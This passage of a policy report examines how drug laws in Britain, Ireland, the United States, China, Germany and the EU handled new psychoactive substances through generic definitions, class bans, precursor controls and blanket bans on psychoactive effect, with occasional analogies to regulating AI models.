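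Researchers complained soon after the law took effect. Industry estimated that it covered more than 40,000 compounds by mistake, and Lord Paddick, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that the number was between 40,000 and 90,000. A poster by the Pistoia Alliance (2024), a group that represents drug companies on such matters, gives an average of about 100,000 at a single large company. These figures evidently count different things, and all of them come directly, or probably indirectly, from the companies that wanted the law changed.

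The council later published its own evidence in *Considerations of barriers to research* (ACMD, 2021). Pharmaceutical companies told it that the 2016 definition had multiplied the number of controlled compounds in their libraries by 8.5 to 150. Each compound had the same legal status as spice, although most do not activate the brain receptor through which cannabis intoxicates people, and companies usually keep them as tiny amounts in solvent, on plates with hundreds of other samples.

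A new licence cost a university between £3,133 and £4,700 and covered one building. It took about a year to obtain, when a research grant might last three years. One doctoral student working on chemical probes for new cancer treatments didn't learn that the compounds were controlled until a supplier asked for a licence. The university didn't have one, so the student changed the direction of the research and moved to the company sponsoring it, which had a licence. Another respondent said that delays in shipping samples across borders had led it to move research programmes out of Britain.

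This evidence is thin. Only 19 organisations and individuals responded, and the council pointed out that those with few problems had little reason to respond. The Home Office had issued fewer than about 50 import and export licences for synthetic cannabinoids a year since 2017. That might mean the burden was small, or that companies were sending the work elsewhere. The case studies support the second explanation but can't show how common it was.

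### Narrowing it again

In December 2017, a year after the definition took effect, the council recommended replacing "univalent" with a closed list of attachments. According to ACMD's *Legitimate use of controlled drugs* (2017), the council reviewed the structures of more than 130 known third-generation cannabinoids and chose the kinds of attachment that appeared most often, plus a few close substitutes. It also considered limiting the types of atom and the number of carbon atoms in each attachment, but that approach was poor at excluding the licensed medicines.

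The new list was narrow enough to make the law's twelve exemptions unnecessary. The council knew the list left out a few active compounds with unusual attachments, but accepted this to free the research compounds from control. The four main lists did not change.

The government accepted the advice in January 2019 and the new wording took effect that November, 35 months after the original. Companies told the council that the number of controlled compounds in their libraries had fallen by up to 60 to 91 per cent. Each company still held 6,000 to 13,000 of them.

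In the Lords debate, Lord Rosser, speaking for the opposition, asked how both the expert council and everyone it consulted had missed the problem. The minister answered that it had come to light only after the law took effect, and promised to write to him about why the council had not foreseen it. The minister's answer is probably true of the research compounds. But the council had known since early 2015 that its wording unintentionally covered a common type of product, and had added exemptions instead of narrowing the wording.

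In 2021 the council considered going further and exempting any compound that tests showed did not activate the cannabis receptor. This would have matched the purpose of the law much better, but the council rejected it as too hard to define and enforce, and noted that no part of the Act defined drugs by their effect. It also rejected a return to naming each compound, which would have given up the protection against future variants. It recommended letting research organisations hold up to 100 milligrams of a compound without a licence, which would keep the definition unchanged but reduce the burden on researchers.

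### Nitazenes and orphines

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that have caused deaths in Britain and elsewhere. In July 2022 the council recommended banning several by name and consulting on a definition for the whole family. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2024) reports that universities and industry, when consulted, identified no legitimate use for any compound covered by the proposed definition, apart from possible research under licence.

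New nitazenes kept appearing in the meantime. In October 2023 the council noted that its proposed definition would not cover ethyleneoxynitazene, which had already been found in Britain. It revised the wording that December (ACMD, 2023) and again in April 2024. Parliament banned 14 nitazenes by name in March 2024 as a stopgap, and the family definition took effect on 15 January 2025, two and a half years after the first advice.

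By then it was probably out of date. ACMD (2024) had proposed another extension in November 2024 to cover a further group of variants, but the government's memorandum on the new law mentions the council's advice only up to April. Officials have to stop revising at some point and put a text before Parliament, and any compound that appears after that has to be left for the next order.

The council's 2022 report also covered brorphine, an opioid from a separate family now known as orphines. Parliament banned brorphine by name in March 2024, but not the rest of the family. Orphines reached the British market in large quantities in spring 2025. Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) records the policing minister telling a committee that they had been involved in at least 22 deaths by July 2026. By then the government had banned seven orphines under a temporary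 order, less than six weeks after the council asked for urgent action. Such an order lasts a year and carries no penalty for simple possession. An opposition member pointed out that Australian researchers had identified 14 orphines, and the minister said that a generic definition would follow.

The temporary order is a reasonable response because the definitions are slow to update. This order was the first in a decade, and the government could have used the power earlier.

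### Generic definitions on the four tests

A generic definition does much better than the Analogue Act on the first test, whether courts can apply it. Once a laboratory has identified the molecule, the answer is the same in every court, and a seller who knows the molecule can find out beforehand whether it is banned. But checking takes expertise. Large companies use special software to compare compounds with the definitions, and only one of nine university respondents told the council that it had any. The store owners in *Makkar* would have struggled to apply the text in the circular themselves, but they could have paid a chemist for a reliable answer. Under the Analogue Act, no chemist could have given them one about an unlisted drug.

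The definitions do moderately well on new variants. In 2015/16 the Home Office scheme found 91 new psychoactive substances across all its samples, and the Act already covered 44 of them. A list of names would presumably have covered fewer. Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that includes many licensed medicines, have no generic definition, so new ones are banned by name. The council learned of 18 new benzodiazepines and related compounds between 2020 and 2024. Parliament banned 15 in January 2025, and by April 2026 the council was reporting on another, ethylbromazolam (ACMD 2026).

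How many harmless substances a generic definition covers depends on the chemical family. The nitazene definition seems to have hindered almost nobody, because no one was using nitazenes for legitimate purposes. The 2016 cannabinoid definition covered far too many harmless compounds, because its building blocks are common in medicinal chemistry. The American Analogue Act avoids this problem by applying only to substances intended for human consumption. Britain's definitions have no such condition, so they cover a compound in a laboratory freezer as well as one sold as spice, and only the licensing rules treat the two differently. The council reported that the American drug agency had found relatively few barriers to research under its own system.

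The definitions affected what shops sold, though not in the way Parliament wanted. In samples from "head shops", which sold legal highs openly, the Home Office scheme recorded 553 detections of new substances outside the Act and 36 of new substances within it. At a music festival it recorded one outside the Act and 47 within it. The festival samples came mostly from bins where people could give up drugs without being prosecuted, which skews them towards illegal drugs, but the contrast is still striking. Shopkeepers, who had premises to lose, apparently took the definitions seriously and stocked substances outside them. Parliament responded to that trade with a blanket ban, the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016.

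The effect of the nitazene definition is harder to determine. The Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from an intergovernmental organisation, reports that nitazenes declined in late 2025 and orphines replaced them. The alert attributes the change to a ban on the nitazene family in China, where much of the supply originates, though Britain's definition also took effect that year.

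## Whole-class bans on fentanyls and synthetic cannabinoids, and what replaced them

China has banned three whole drug families: fentanyls in 2019, synthetic cannabinoids in 2021 and nitazenes in 2025. The United States banned unlisted relatives of fentanyl in 2018. These class bans use generic definitions, as British law does, but China's applied much closer to the source, since Chinese factories supplied buyers around the world. The bans are about the closest thing drug policy has to a natural experiment on what sellers do when an entire family becomes illegal at once. However, other things changed in the same years, and some of the most quoted figures turn out to be smaller when checked.

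### The American ban on fentanyl's relatives

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Doctors use it for severe pain, so it is in Schedule II rather than Schedule I. By 2016 traffickers were also selling close relatives of fentanyl that were on no schedule at all. The DEA could list a new one by emergency order, but an order typically took more than a year, and other variants appeared in the meantime. In February 2018 the DEA put the whole family of unscheduled relatives into Schedule I for two years.

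The order covered any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, such as replacing one of fentanyl's rings with a different one. The DEA modelled the definition on Britain's from 1986, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. After several extensions, Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act).

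The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is illegal even if it isn't listed. The judges in *Roberts* had wanted something like this for analogues.

### Fewer variants, more fentanyl

GAO compared several measures before and after the American and Chinese bans.

| Measure | Before | After | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory reports of fentanyl variants not listed by name | 7,058 (2016–17) | 787 (2018–19) | The DEA listed 11 variants by name just before its order |
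| New fentanyl variants that the DEA identified | 26 (January 2016 to January 2018) | 12 (February 2018 to July 2020) | China's ban began in the middle of the later period |
| US border seizures of fentanyl and variants from China | 352 (fiscal 2018) | 10 (first ten months of fiscal 2020) | Much of the fall came before China's ban |
| The same, from Mexico | 220 (fiscal 2018) | 669 (first ten months of fiscal 2020) | Production in Mexico was already growing |

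The figure in the first row fell by 89 per cent, mostly because the DEA listed the 11 variants by name and they no longer counted as unlisted. Laboratories reported those variants another 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. With these reports included, the fall is about 17 per cent.

The second row is better evidence for the ban. The DEA went from finding about one new variant a month to one every two and a half months, and the later ones were rare. Laboratories had reported one older variant, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 later variants. This is the change one would expect if new variants had appealed mainly because they were unscheduled. DEA officials called the class order the main cause, while GAO declined to name one.

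The class-wide ban gave traffickers a reason to stop designing fentanyl variants, but no new reason to stop selling opioids. Fentanyl itself was already illegal to traffic, and the trade in it grew. The CDC found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its variants fell. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* show that federal fentanyl sentencings roughly quadrupled, from 895 in fiscal 2019 to 3,639 in fiscal 2024. Sentencings for variants, most of them presumably variants already banned by name, rose from 126 to 348.

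### China's fentanyl ban

China's ban took effect on 1 May 2019. American officials considered its definition slightly broader than their own because it included some of the ingredients. Seizures of fentanyl arriving from China almost stopped, but they had already dropped substantially in the 16 months before the ban. Manufacturers may have anticipated the law. American inspectors had also become better at detecting fentanyl at the border, and the DEA's class order was in force.

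Over the same period, trafficking groups in Mexico imported more fentanyl ingredients and made the drug there. Average monthly seizures from all countries rose from 66 to 92. GAO could not separate fentanyl from its variants in the customs records, and seizures depend on how hard inspectors look, so these figures don't measure supply directly. Still, the increase makes it hard to argue that the Chinese ban reduced the amount of fentanyl reaching the United States. TalkingDrugs, a drug policy website, says some of the trade also moved to India, but its example is a set of arrests in 2018, before the ban.

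### Cannabinoids outside China's list

The cannabinoid ban shows evasion more clearly. China announced it on 11 May 2021 and brought it into force on 1 July, according to *Announcement to place synthetic cannabinoids under generic control* (2021), a notice from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The ban covers compounds built on any of seven core structures. Within months, chemists were finding compounds built on an eighth, now called OXIZIDs. Of the seven synthetic cannabinoids that countries in East and Southeast Asia reported for the first time in 2021, UNODC counted four as OXIZIDs.

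*Identification of AD-18, 5F-MDA-19, and pentyl MDA-19 in seized materials* (2021) is a laboratory study of what police seized after the ban. It reports two OXIZIDs and a third compound, AD-18, which falls outside the definition for a different reason. AD-18 has the same indole core as JWH-018, but the link from that core to the rest of the molecule is not one of the types listed in the definition.

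The timing suggests that manufacturers read the definition and designed around it, but researchers in New York found an OXIZID in three hair samples taken from nightclub-goers on 20 June 2021, before the ban took effect. Hair retains traces of drugs for several months, so some of that exposure may have come before the ban was even announced. The ban probably turned an obscure existing drug into a commercial product rather than prompting its invention.

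Some sellers have since stopped selling finished drugs. *"Do It Yourself" Synthetic Cannabinoid Receptor Agonist Precursors as a Ban-Evading Strategy* (2025) describes kits and semi-finished cannabinoids sold online, which leave the last step of the chemistry to the user or a middleman. The product that crosses the border is therefore outside the banned class, and the banned drug doesn't exist until someone completes that step. Adapters for AI models pose a similar problem for people drafting laws, because an adapter does nothing until a user combines it with the base model.

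### Germany and the LSD variants

Germany's New Psychoactive Substances Act came into force in November 2016. It first covered two families, synthetic cannabinoids and phenethylamines (including cathinones). A 2019 amendment added more, including a group that covered 1P-LSD, a legal substitute for LSD that online shops were selling openly.

1P-LSD is LSD with a small extra group on one nitrogen atom. Enzymes in the body appear to remove the group, leaving LSD. Germany's definition was written for this family of compounds, but it covered only certain groups in that position, so sellers switched to unlisted groups and kept the same skeleton. They moved to 1cP-LSD, which Germany banned in 2021, then to 1V-LSD, which it banned in 2022, and then to a product they called 1D-LSD.

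A definition that included anything the body turns into LSD would have covered all of them. Britain's entry for ecgonine works in a similar way, and the court in *Roberts* relied on the same kind of evidence about GHB. The drawback is that a laboratory would have to show what the body turns each new compound into.

### From fentanyls to nitazenes to orphines

Nitazenes act on the same receptors in the brain as fentanyl but have a different chemical skeleton, so neither the American nor the Chinese fentanyl ban covers them. Five nitazenes had appeared on the European market by late 2020, about a year and a half after China's fentanyl ban. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) reports that ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes in 2024, compared with 380 in 2022.

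China responded to nitazenes much as it had to fentanyl, listing seven of them one at a time before banning the whole family (TalkingDrugs, *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?*). Orphines then spread. Euronews (2026) reports nine new orphines since 2024 and links them to more than 30 deaths. EUDA's figure of 18 is lower because it includes only deaths with confirmed exposure.

It is plausible, but hard to prove, that the ban on fentanyls led to the nitazenes. A chemical company that can no longer sell fentanyls has an obvious reason to offer another strong opioid, and the first nitazenes arrived at about the right time. However, the large increase in Europe came several years later, after the Taliban had banned opium growing in Afghanistan, which supplied most of Europe's heroin. Dealers may have wanted nitazenes mainly in case heroin ran short.

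The dates are a problem for the second link. Orphines reached the British market in large quantities in spring 2025, before China's nitazene ban took effect in July. Suppliers could have been preparing for that ban, or reacting to Britain's own definition, which came into force that January. The Colombo Plan's explanation may still hold for the later decline in nitazenes. The record supports the more modest claim that outlawing one chemical family has not stopped suppliers from finding another. Chemists have found strong opioids in at least three families.

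The success of a class ban should therefore be judged by more than the decline in fentanyl variants. By that measure alone the problem looks nearly solved, but poisons units are seeing a different opioid, and less is known about its strength and fewer routine tests detect it.

### Banning compounds that nobody has tested

The American definition depends on structure alone. GAO estimated that it might cover thousands of substances, many of which nobody has made. The DEA justified the definition by saying that molecules with similar structures usually have similar effects, which is a working assumption of drug research. It knew of exceptions. In 1985 it temporarily banned benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because their structures resembled fentanyl's, then stopped controlling both the next year for lack of evidence that anyone would abuse them.

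The 2018 definition leaves out the changes that produce those two substances. Even so, an advocacy group told GAO that after 2018 prosecutors had charged at least three people with Schedule I offences over benzylfentanyl. Federal prosecutors said such a case was unlikely if the substance had no effect, but they had no written guidance on handling one.

No one knows how many of the untested compounds are harmless or useful, and the evidence is mixed. By March 2021 the federal health department had evaluated 15 variants covered by the order and found that all were active opioids with high potential for abuse. But this sample was skewed, because all 15 had turned up in police laboratories and traffickers choose compounds that work. The DEA had individually listed 31 compounds that would otherwise have met the definition, and five of these have medical uses, including remifentanil, a painkiller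 used in surgery. That sample was skewed too, because drug companies had looked for medicines.

Health officials would have preferred a definition that included a drug's effect on the body. The DEA objected that no one would then know whether a new compound was illegal until someone had tested it. Congress had already combined structure and effect in 2012, when it banned compounds in five structural classes of synthetic cannabinoid only if they act on the cannabinoid receptor. The receptor condition greatly helps researchers who hold inactive compounds, but prosecutors would need a laboratory test of each new drug to prove it was met.

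The effect on research is hard to measure. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances in the first two years. It took a median of 56 days to process a complete application, and at most 216, but state and university approvals could bring the total to more than a year. The approval rate also excludes anyone who chose an easier subject instead of applying. One researcher at a small institution told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because he could not manage the process without administrative support.

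The HALT Fentanyl Act removes some of these obstacles. A scientist who is already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs, and whose project has federal health, defence or veterans' funding, can begin 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. Colleagues can work under one person's registration, and an already registered scientist can keep studying a compound that becomes illegal partway through a study. In 2019 a federal working group recommended a quicker way to take harmless compounds off the schedule, but Congress did not adopt it. That omission matters more than the paperwork, because a ban on untested compounds is easier to defend when those found harmless are promptly removed from it.

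Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, opposed simply extending the ban because of unjust prosecutions and lost research, but it also thought that letting the ban lapse without a replacement would lose its deterrent effect. Most of the serious disagreement was about the terms of the ban, and few people defended unlimited trade in fentanyl variants.

### Precursors and designer precursors

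Governments also try to control precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs, much as some of them restrict the chips used to train AI models. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so governments usually require a licence rather than ban them. Manufacturers have responded as they did to bans on drugs, by switching to unlisted chemicals. These "designer precursors" have almost no use outside research and can be converted into a listed precursor or directly into a drug.

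The European Union's latest measure still lists chemicals by name. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) adds nine precursors to the category with the strictest controls. Companies need a licence to trade in or use them, authorisation to import or export them, and secure premises to store them. Eight are used to make four cathinones, including mephedrone, and the ninth is used to make amphetamine. Two of the nine are also used to make bupropion, which treats depression and helps people stop smoking, and a third is used to make a muscle relaxant.

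Each of the eight cathinone precursors has either a methyl group or a chlorine atom at one of two positions on a ring, with or without a bromine atom elsewhere. A one-sentence generic definition could describe them all. None of the entries covers a version with fluorine in place of chlorine.

Listing the ingredients for mephedrone was slow, too. Officials discussed the proposal in detail in April 2025, and the controls applied from 18 September 2026, according to EUDA (2026). Four months of that delay were deliberate, to give medicine makers time to obtain licences. In the meantime, anyone making mephedrone could buy the ingredients with fewer checks.

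The Commission had already conceded the weakness of this approach. Its proposed law, *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025), explains that whenever officials list a chemical, criminals can "tweak some molecules" to produce a new one, often faster than officials can list it. It would ban designer precursors by default, except in small quantities for research, and would let officials list families of chemicals by describing a base molecule and a limited number of precise changes to it.

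The Commission rejected a version with broader families because it would cost more to enforce, and some member states doubted that they could screen for so many substances. Businesses asked for a registry number for every banned chemical so their software could check orders automatically, but a list of numbers cannot include a molecule that nobody has made. The proposal was still under negotiation in mid-November 2026, according to BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, and most of it would not apply until three years after it entered into force.

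### Class bans on the four tests

Courts should find a class ban much easier to apply than the Analogue Act. Prosecutors told GAO about three Analogue Act cases involving the same substance, which counted as an analogue in two of them but not in the third. But the American class ban has had little testing in court. Federal prosecutors had used it in only eight cases by December 2020.

Whether a class ban prevents new variants depends on where its definition draws the boundary. The fentanyl definition covered enough of the family that makers had little reason to invent new fentanyls. Within months of China's cannabinoid ban, new drugs appeared just outside its definition, and Germany had to amend its own definition each time makers changed one part of the LSD molecule. The market may explain the difference as much as the drafting does, since fentanyl traffickers already had a cheap illegal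 product to sell and shops selling legal LSD substitutes did not.

Class bans cover more harmless substances than the Analogue Act does, because they apply even if a substance has no effect on the mind and nobody intends people to consume it. They can also lead to harsher sentences for weaker drugs. GAO notes that a trafficker generally faces at least ten years for 400 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl, but for only 100 grams if it contains a fentanyl analogue. Any detectable amount of the analogue is enough, so a mixture with a trace of a weak one can bring a heavier sentence than the same weight of a mixture containing ordinary fentanyl.

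The bans changed which drugs suppliers made and may have helped change where they made them. We lack evidence that the bans reduced the total supply of opioids or synthetic cannabinoids. The drop in new fentanyl variants is still a real gain, and probably the best result of any of these laws.

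## Blanket bans in Ireland and Britain: banning by effect on the mind

A blanket ban defines what is illegal by a substance's effect on the person who takes it, whereas the laws described so far all start from molecular structure. Ireland passed the first such ban in 2010 and Britain followed in 2016, both to deal with head shops that switched to new compounds when the old ones became illegal.

### Why medicines law was not enough

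Some governments first tried their existing medicines laws. Companies need official permission to sell a medicine, so a government that classes a new drug as a medicine can stop its sale without showing that it does harm. *Can new psychoactive substances be regulated effectively* (Reuter and Pardo, 2016) cites accounts of Austria quickly ending the open sale of spice this way.

German prosecutors tried the same approach against two men who sold herbal mixtures containing synthetic cannabinoids as "air fresheners". According to Courthouse News, Germany's drug law did not yet cover the mixtures, so prosecutors charged the men with selling unsafe medicines and won convictions. The men appealed, and the German appeal court asked the EU Court of Justice whether such mixtures were medicines (UNODC, 2014).

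In July 2014 the EU court ruled that synthetic marijuana was not a medicine. *Synthetic Marijuana Not a "Medicinal Product"* (2014), a legal case note, includes the official summary of the ruling. The EU definition of a medicine excludes harmful substances that alter how the body works without any benefit to health and that people take only to become intoxicated. The case note concludes that laws on medicines and consumer safety are unsuitable for penalising the sale of new drugs.

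Reuter and Pardo had some sympathy with the court's reasoning. They called the medicines route "legerdemain, if not downright deception", because sellers of these drugs offer pleasure, not treatment. But they also thought the route was quick and proportionate. After the ruling, no EU member state could use it. Germany later wrote the family definitions in its 2016 Act. In Britain, a government expert panel recommended a blanket ban three months after the ruling.

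### Ireland's head shops

Ireland had acted four years earlier. In May 2010 the government brought more than 200 substances under its main drug law, some by name and some by generic definition, according to a minister's account to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2016). Police visited every head shop and asked for a list of its stock. Within three weeks the number of shops fell from 102 to 36 (The Irish Times, *Government decision in 2010 shut down 'head shops' overnight*).

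Some of the remaining shops switched to compounds outside the order. One was naphyrone, which Britain's cathinone definition also failed to cover at about that time. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, responded with a new law, which he described as a "catch all" in a statement that the HRB National Drugs Library (2010) published on 23 August, the day the law took effect.

The *Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010* covers any substance, plant or fungus that can stimulate or depress the central nervous system strongly enough to cause hallucinations or a "significant" disturbance or change in movement, thinking, behaviour, perception, awareness or mood. It also covers anything that can cause dependence. Selling such a substance is an offence if the seller knows it is being bought for human consumption, or is reckless about whether it is. Simple possession is not an offence.

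The drafters evidently knew that sellers marked packets "not for human consumption". A court can disregard the label and consider whether the shop also displayed drug paraphernalia, and whether the price and quantity make sense for any lawful use. If those facts make it reasonable to assume the seller knew that buyers would consume the product, the seller has to persuade the court otherwise. Congress added similar factors to the US Analogue Act eight years later.

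Police can act against a shop without prosecuting it first. A superintendent can serve a notice telling the shop to stop selling a product. If the shop carries on, a court can order it to stop, and breaking that order is a crime. A court that convicts a seller can also close the business.

By 7 October 2010 only 11 head shops were open, and police suspected none of them of selling harmful psychoactive products. Ahern gave these figures in *Dail Eireann debate. Written answer 337* (2010) and reported a police view that the Act had had an immediate positive effect. The dates suggest the Act deserves less credit, because 66 of the 91 shops that closed between May and October did so in the three weeks after the May order, before the Oireachtas had passed the blanket ban. The Act probably stopped the remaining shops from restocking, which listing substances by name had not done.

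There were few prosecutions. In April 2011 police found a head shop selling *Salvia divinorum*, a hallucinogenic plant, and a court later convicted and fined the owner. A law can deter people without many prosecutions, but because there were so few, Irish courts rarely had to decide what counted as psychoactive.

Academic commentators were mostly hostile to Ireland's approach. *Impact of legislation to control head shops* (Connolly, 2012) describes Reuter as extremely critical of it, including the official analysis of the law's likely impact. Later evidence on drug use is more favourable. Surveys cited by the HRB National Drugs Library (2026) found that recent use of new psychoactive substances fell from 3.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in 2010–11 to 0.8 per cent in 2019–20. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin found less use, and less problematic use, among teenagers at a drug treatment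 service in the year after the law changed, though they could not show that the head shop closures caused this.

A European poll cited by Reuter and Pardo seems to point the other way. In it, 22 per cent of Irish people aged 15 to 24 reported using these drugs, against an average of 8 per cent. But the poll apparently measured lifetime use, so it would have included use from the years when the shops were open. Drug-related hospital admissions among young Irish adults had been rising but began to fall in June 2010. That fits the May order and the first wave of closures better than the blanket ban, which came into force in August.

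### Britain's wider definition

The UK's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* took effect on 26 May 2016. It covers any non-exempt substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has a psychoactive effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's "mental functioning or emotional state". Inhaling the fumes from a substance counts as consuming it.

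Ireland's definition requires a significant change, but Britain's has neither that threshold nor a minimum dose. BarristerBlogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) points out that Britain's wording could cover air freshener, flowers and incense, but concedes that this objection is slightly frivolous because nobody will prosecute a florist. The more serious problem is that, with a definition this wide, what the law bans in practice depends mostly on the exemptions and on prosecutors' judgement.

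The exemptions cover medicines, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, and ordinary food and drink without a psychoactive additive. Drugs controlled under the 1971 Act are also exempt, because that Act already sets out offences for them. Ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval, after consulting the ACMD. They might need to, as Ireland's list shows. It originally exempted tobacco products but did not mention nicotine on its own, although nicotine causes dependence. According to the Irish Statute Book (2026), a law on tobacco and nicotine inhaling products inserted a new exclusion in December 2023, presumably for vapes.

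The British offences depend heavily on what the accused knew.

| Conduct | What the person must have known about the substance | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying, importing or exporting | Knew or suspected that it was psychoactive, or ought to have | 7 years |
| Producing, or possessing with intent to supply | Knew or suspected that it was psychoactive | 7 years |
| Possessing for personal use in prison or other custody | Knew or suspected that it was psychoactive | 2 years |
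| Possessing for personal use anywhere else | Not an offence | None |

A supplier commits an offence only if they also know, or are reckless about, whether someone is likely to take the substance for its effect on the mind. A hardware shop can therefore sell solvents to decorators, and a drug company can store thousands of psychoactive compounds. This spares researchers much of the trouble that the 2016 cannabinoid definition caused them. Approved scientific research also has a separate exemption.

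The British Act's knowledge requirement is much easier for prosecutors to meet than the American one. The *Makkar* convictions were overturned because knowing a drug's effect does not prove knowledge of its structure. Structure does not matter under the British Act, so knowing the effect is enough.

The Act has no general possession offence because it was meant to focus on sellers, but it still reaches some users. Someone who orders a single packet from a foreign website for personal use is importing it, and someone who gives some to a friend is supplying it. Both face the same maximum sentence as a wholesaler. Reuter and Pardo objected to this, and to the Act's single maximum for every drug. The 1971 Act sets a longer maximum for dealing heroin than for dealing cannabis, but a judge sentencing the seller of a new compound under the blanket ban may have no evidence of how dangerous it is.

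### Proving that a substance affects the mind

The ACMD warned ministers in 2015 that prosecutors might be unable to prove psychoactivity to the standard a criminal court requires. In a letter quoted by Reuter and Pardo, the council wrote that no biochemical test could establish it, and that the only definitive evidence was human experience, which usually goes unrecorded. Salvia shows the difficulty, because its main active ingredient acts on opioid receptors but causes hallucinations, not the pain relief this might suggest.

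The council proposed a narrower definition that covered only compounds whose effects, on the nervous system or in a laboratory test, were identical or "pharmacologically similar" to those of drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. This would have tied the ban to drugs Parliament had already judged harmful. The Home Secretary objected to the phrase "similar to", which was reasonable given the American litigation over "substantially similar".

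The government kept its broad definition and built a system for proving that a substance meets it, which the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes. A forensic laboratory first identifies the substance by matching it to a reference sample. Scientists then test the compound outside the body, for example to see whether it activates the receptor through which cannabis works. If it does, an expert explains to the court why this means the compound can be expected to affect the mind. Police can reuse the results in later cases. If a compound hasn't been tested, they have to commission the tests and then decide whether to go ahead with the case.

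This is indirect evidence, since a result in a dish does not show what happens in a person. Defendants in several cases argued that such evidence was not enough for synthetic cannabinoids, but Crown Court judges rejected the argument each time. Scottish law requires corroboration, so prosecutors there had no suitable evidence until May 2017, a year after the ban began.

Under a ban on effects, the police therefore still had to identify the molecule, and someone still had to test it. The advantage over a list is that the sale was already illegal while this work was done. A rule covering any AI model able to perform a specified dangerous task would need an equivalent of the receptor test, and evidence that a laboratory score predicts what people could do with the model.

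### Poppers and laughing gas

The two biggest arguments over the definition were about substances that were not new. One was poppers, which are alkyl nitrites, liquids whose vapour people inhale for a brief rush. The ACMD had concluded a few years earlier that they did too little harm to be a problem for society. Reuter and Pardo, writing in spring 2016, report that Parliament removed poppers from the ban at the last minute, but they are not among the exemptions in the Act as passed. The government relied instead on the ACMD's advice, in March 2016, that poppers act on the body outside the brain and affect the brain only indirectly, so they were not psychoactive in the Act's sense. That reading was convenient, but the definition does not contain the word "directly".

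Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was discovered in the eighteenth century. Hospitals use it as an anaesthetic, and caterers use small canisters of it to whip cream. Defendants who had sold canisters for people to inhale argued that the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt. German prosecutors had earlier called spice a medicine in order to convict its sellers. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that whether nitrous oxide is a medicine depends on the particular product, and that canisters not made for medical use and intended by their sellers for recreation were not medicines. In *R v Rochester* (2018), the same court held that nitrous oxide can produce a psychoactive effect.

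The prosecution won on both points, but the rulings did little to reduce use. The Home Office found that 2.3 per cent of adults under 60 in England and Wales used nitrous oxide in 2017/18, the same share as in 2013/14. That was nearly six times the share who used other new psychoactive substances. In November 2023 the government went against the ACMD's advice and moved the gas into Class C of the 1971 Act, which made it a crime to possess it for its effects. Ministers evidently thought a ban on supply was not enough for a product with so many lawful buyers.

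### The 2018 review

The Act required the Home Office to review it after 30 months. The government had set four aims: to end open sales, stop the cycle of bans and new variants, reduce use and reduce harm. Officials compared data from before and after the ban, with no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once. They used no data published after 6 August 2018. The most common synthetic cannabinoids came under the 1971 Act seven months after the ban began, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two laws. The department was assessing its own law, although an ACMD working group commented on drafts of the review.

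The ban's clearest effect was on shops. Within six months, police forces reported that 31 head shops had closed and another 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances. Police had also made 492 arrests. Prosecutors in England, Wales and Scotland brought 272 cases and won 183 convictions by the end of 2017 (March 2018 in Scotland). In 2017 the English and Welsh courts handled 215 prosecutions under the blanket ban, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act.

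As in Ireland, much of the retail trade had ended before the ban took effect. Scottish authorities had nearly eliminated it with an operation in October 2015. In Northern Ireland, the police and Belfast City Council had used consumer protection rules, and every shop had reportedly stopped selling. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed in the final week, before police could deliver their warning letters. Those shops were presumably reacting to the coming ban, but the Scottish and Northern Irish cases suggest that determined officials could have shut down much of the trade without it.

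| Measure | Before | After | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who used in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17 and 2017/18) | Household survey, so it misses prisoners and most homeless people |
| The same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% | As above |
| Users who last obtained the drug from a shop | 25% (2015/16) | 13% (2016/17) | The later question also covered nitrous oxide |
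| Scottish prisoners who had used while in prison | 11% (2015) | 18% (2017) | Self-reported |
| Deaths involving these drugs, England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) | Small numbers |
| Deaths involving these drugs, Scotland | 125 (same year) | 304 (same year) | Mostly etizolam, usually with other drugs |
| New substances first identified in Britain | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) | Small and changing set of samples |

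The best evidence that the ban worked is the fall in adult use, from about 244,000 users to 121,000 over two years. People may have become less willing to admit taking something illegal, but the Home Office thought this unlikely because reported use did not fall among people who took no other illegal drug. That argument is weak, since the figure for those people was only 0.1 per cent to begin with. A more persuasive reason is that survey respondents kept reporting other illegal drugs at about the same rate.

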